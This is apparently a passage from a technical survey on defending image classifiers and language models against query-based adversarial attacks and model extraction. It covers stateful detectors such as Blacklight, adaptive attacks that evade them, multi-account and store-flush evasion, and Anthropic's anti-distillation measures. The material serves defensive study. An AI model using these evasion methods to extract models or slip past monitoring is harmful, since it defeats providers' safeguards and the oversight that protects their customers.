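Comparing a new picture with every earlier one is slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million others. Their detector, Blacklight, replaces each picture with a fingerprint of 50 numbers that can be looked up almost instantly.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window along the pixels and turns the contents of each window into a number with a one-way hash function. Such a function is infeasible to reverse and gives unrelated outputs for even slightly different inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a window of 20 gives 3,053 hashes. Blacklight sorts these by size and keeps the first 50 as the picture's fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 windows, so it changes only about 0.3 hashes in the fingerprint on average. A secret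 value in the hash stops attackers from computing fingerprints themselves.

The service flags a query that shares more than T of its S = 50 hashes with any earlier one. If D of a picture's N hashes differ from those of another picture, the chance of a match is at most

Σ from k = T + 1 to S of C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In experiments, the real rate was close to this limit. If half the hashes differ, the limit is about 44% for T = 25 but only a few in a million for T = 40. If a tenth differ, it is still about 97% for T = 40. A provider can therefore make accidental matches rare and still catch close copies.

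Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four sets of images. On digits, the results were:

| Attack | Average queries before detection | Share of attack queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 2 | 99.4% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, labels only | 2 | 98.9% |
| ECO, a search that uses scores | 2 | 99.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 98.3% |
| Boundary Attack | 19 | 61.6% |

Blacklight rejects the queries it flags, and none of these attacks then succeeded within 100,000 queries. Rejecting queries is more useful than banning accounts if the attacker has many accounts. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the detector by Chen and colleagues flagged less than 2% of attack queries. This follows from its design, since it raises only one alarm per 51 queries.

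### Attacks that adapt

Later attacks have evaded these detectors. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examined several of them, including Blacklight and the detector by Chen and colleagues, and concluded that they were not yet secure. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected their attack 0% of the time, although it had caught all five attacks in its designers' tests. The new attack's small number of queries alone does not explain this, since Blacklight usually flagged the earlier attacks by the sixth query.

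*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists further attacks that evade similarity-based detectors. It proposes checking suspicious query sequences a second time, using how the classifier's scores change over time. During an attack, each score depends on earlier ones in a way that scores for harmless pictures should not.

A detector's success rate therefore applies only to the attacks that existed when its designers measured it. PRADA, Blacklight and the 2019 detector were all attacked by their own designers, but outsiders later attacked them more successfully. The most informative tests come from people who know exactly how a detector works and have no stake in its success.

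### False alarms at scale

Li and colleagues say that a model can receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. At 10 million, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query would raise 10,000 false alarms a day. If 1,000 of the day's queries belonged to attacks and the detector flagged 900 of them, only 8% of its alarms would be real. For half to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

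The effect of false alarms on customers depends on how the provider responds. If false alarms occur at random, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of triggering at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 10,000 queries, an alarm is almost certain. A provider that closed accounts at the first alarm would soon lose its biggest customers, and Chen and colleagues concede that a lower false-alarm rate may be necessary in practice. If the provider rejected only the flagged queries, an honest customer would lose about one answer in 1,000.

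In real use, false alarms would also cluster, because some legitimate customers send many similar images. Security cameras send nearly identical frames, shops photograph one product several times, and programs resend a picture when the connection fails. Tuning a detector on random photographs doesn't account for these patterns.

### Many accounts and long memories

Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. The detectors by Juuti and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues keep separate records for each client, so they depend on accounts being hard to get, for example because each one needs a valid credit card or phone number. Such requirements are a weak barrier to a large operation. The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February could lose 97 accounts on each of about 200 pictures before running out.

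Blacklight keeps one store of query fingerprints for all accounts, so opening another account does not help the attacker. But queries from two honest customers who send the same press photograph will also match. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store every day or two to limit its size. A patient attacker can wait until then and continue without matching earlier queries.

Stored queries also create a privacy risk. They may contain medical images or loan applications from people who have never heard of the provider, and a thief or a court order could expose them. The first version of the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues keeps every query in full. Chen and colleagues store 512 bytes per picture, so even a user who sent the maximum that Google allowed in 2019 would fill only 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which would cost $0.14 a month to store. However, those bytes record what the picture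 looks like, so they also reveal something about its content.

Blacklight's hashes reveal less because nobody can feasibly turn them back into a picture. But anyone who has the stored hashes and the secret value can compute a known picture's fingerprint and check whether someone sent that picture.

### A theoretical limit

In 2023, Ari Karchmer asked whether a detector that only observes queries could provably stop model extraction while letting honest clients use the model freely. He proved that no efficient detector of this kind can guarantee both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent.

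The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem, is very hard. The problem is to find a secret list of bits given many sums of randomly chosen bits in the list, when some of the sums are wrong. If this problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can send queries that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest ones, and use a secret of their own to learn the model from the answers.

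The theorem does not show that such attacks are practical against commercial image classifiers, and it concerns copying, not adversarial examples. It applies only to detectors that rely on the queries alone, so a provider can still use other evidence, such as who paid for an account.

### What Anthropic measured

In February 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed recent account of defending a commercial model against copying at scale. It described how the company recognised the distillation campaigns against Claude. A single request could look harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step. Anthropic responded with automated detection and stricter identity checks on the kinds of account that attackers exploited most. It also shared technical evidence with other companies, but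 it gave no figure for how well these measures worked.

On October 12, Anthropic estimated that new measures had reduced the amount of data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The estimate counts tokens of Claude's reasoning, the text the model produces before its answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that companies usually hide the full reasoning from users.

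Several of the measures directly protect the reasoning that Claude models produce. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that older Claude models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and that with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning from it. Two additional models look for attempts to extract reasoning. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic also closes linked accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that Anthropic limits usage by persistent offenders.

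Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the estimate. The company can measure extraction only on its own platform, and it cannot easily count what it fails to recognise. A fall in harvested reasoning is also weak evidence of how many ordinary answers the laboratories still collect, or whether they have moved to another provider. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company does not know how long the defences will hold.

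The measures also disadvantage honest customers. Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but since September 24 it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, including any it blocks by mistake. It also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

A provider of classifiers could adopt the identity checks, the search for linked accounts, the usage limits and the fees for blocked queries. Protecting reasoning text has no close equivalent, because the label is what the customer pays for. The closest measure is to withhold scores and explanations.

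### Limits, prices and puzzles

Rate limits mostly affect attacks that need many queries. In 2019, Google's Cloud Vision allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that speed, the 2.7 million queries that Ilyas and colleagues needed to produce a chosen wrong label would take 25 hours, and the Boundary Attack above would take eight minutes. A search with 20 queries would take less than a second, and a limit low enough to stop it would make the service useless to honest customers.

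Higher prices have the same weakness, since they affect customers with large workloads most. In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and colleagues proposed instead that the user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The puzzle gets harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model. They reported that this increased the computing effort of extraction up to 100 times but at most doubled it for ordinary users. Attackers whose queries resemble an honest customer's would presumably get easy puzzles too, and a few harder puzzles would barely slow a short boundary search.

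### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark made of secret inputs with unusual labels helps a classifier's owner identify a copy only if the copy gives those inputs the same labels. A copy trained on the classifier's outputs for other inputs may never learn those labels.

In 2019, Sebastian Szyller, who also worked on PRADA, and colleagues proposed a solution called DAWN, which returns a wrong label for fewer than 0.5% of a client's queries and records these errors. A copy trained on the answers learns the errors too. If an independent model had a 10% chance of matching each recorded error, its chance of matching at least 50 out of 100 would be less than one in 10²³, so a model that does so is almost certainly a copy. However, honest customers also get wrong labels, up to 50 in 10,000 queries.

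In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues avoided this by training the classifier to use the same internal features for the watermark as for its normal task, so that a copy would probably learn both. They could identify a copy with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, and their classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average.

Attackers may be able to remove such watermarks. Nils Lukas and colleagues tested a range of published watermarks for image classifiers in 2022 and found that none was robust in practice. The owner also has to find the copied model and be able to query it. This is possible if a competitor sells access to the copy, but not if an attacker keeps it private and uses it to craft adversarial examples.
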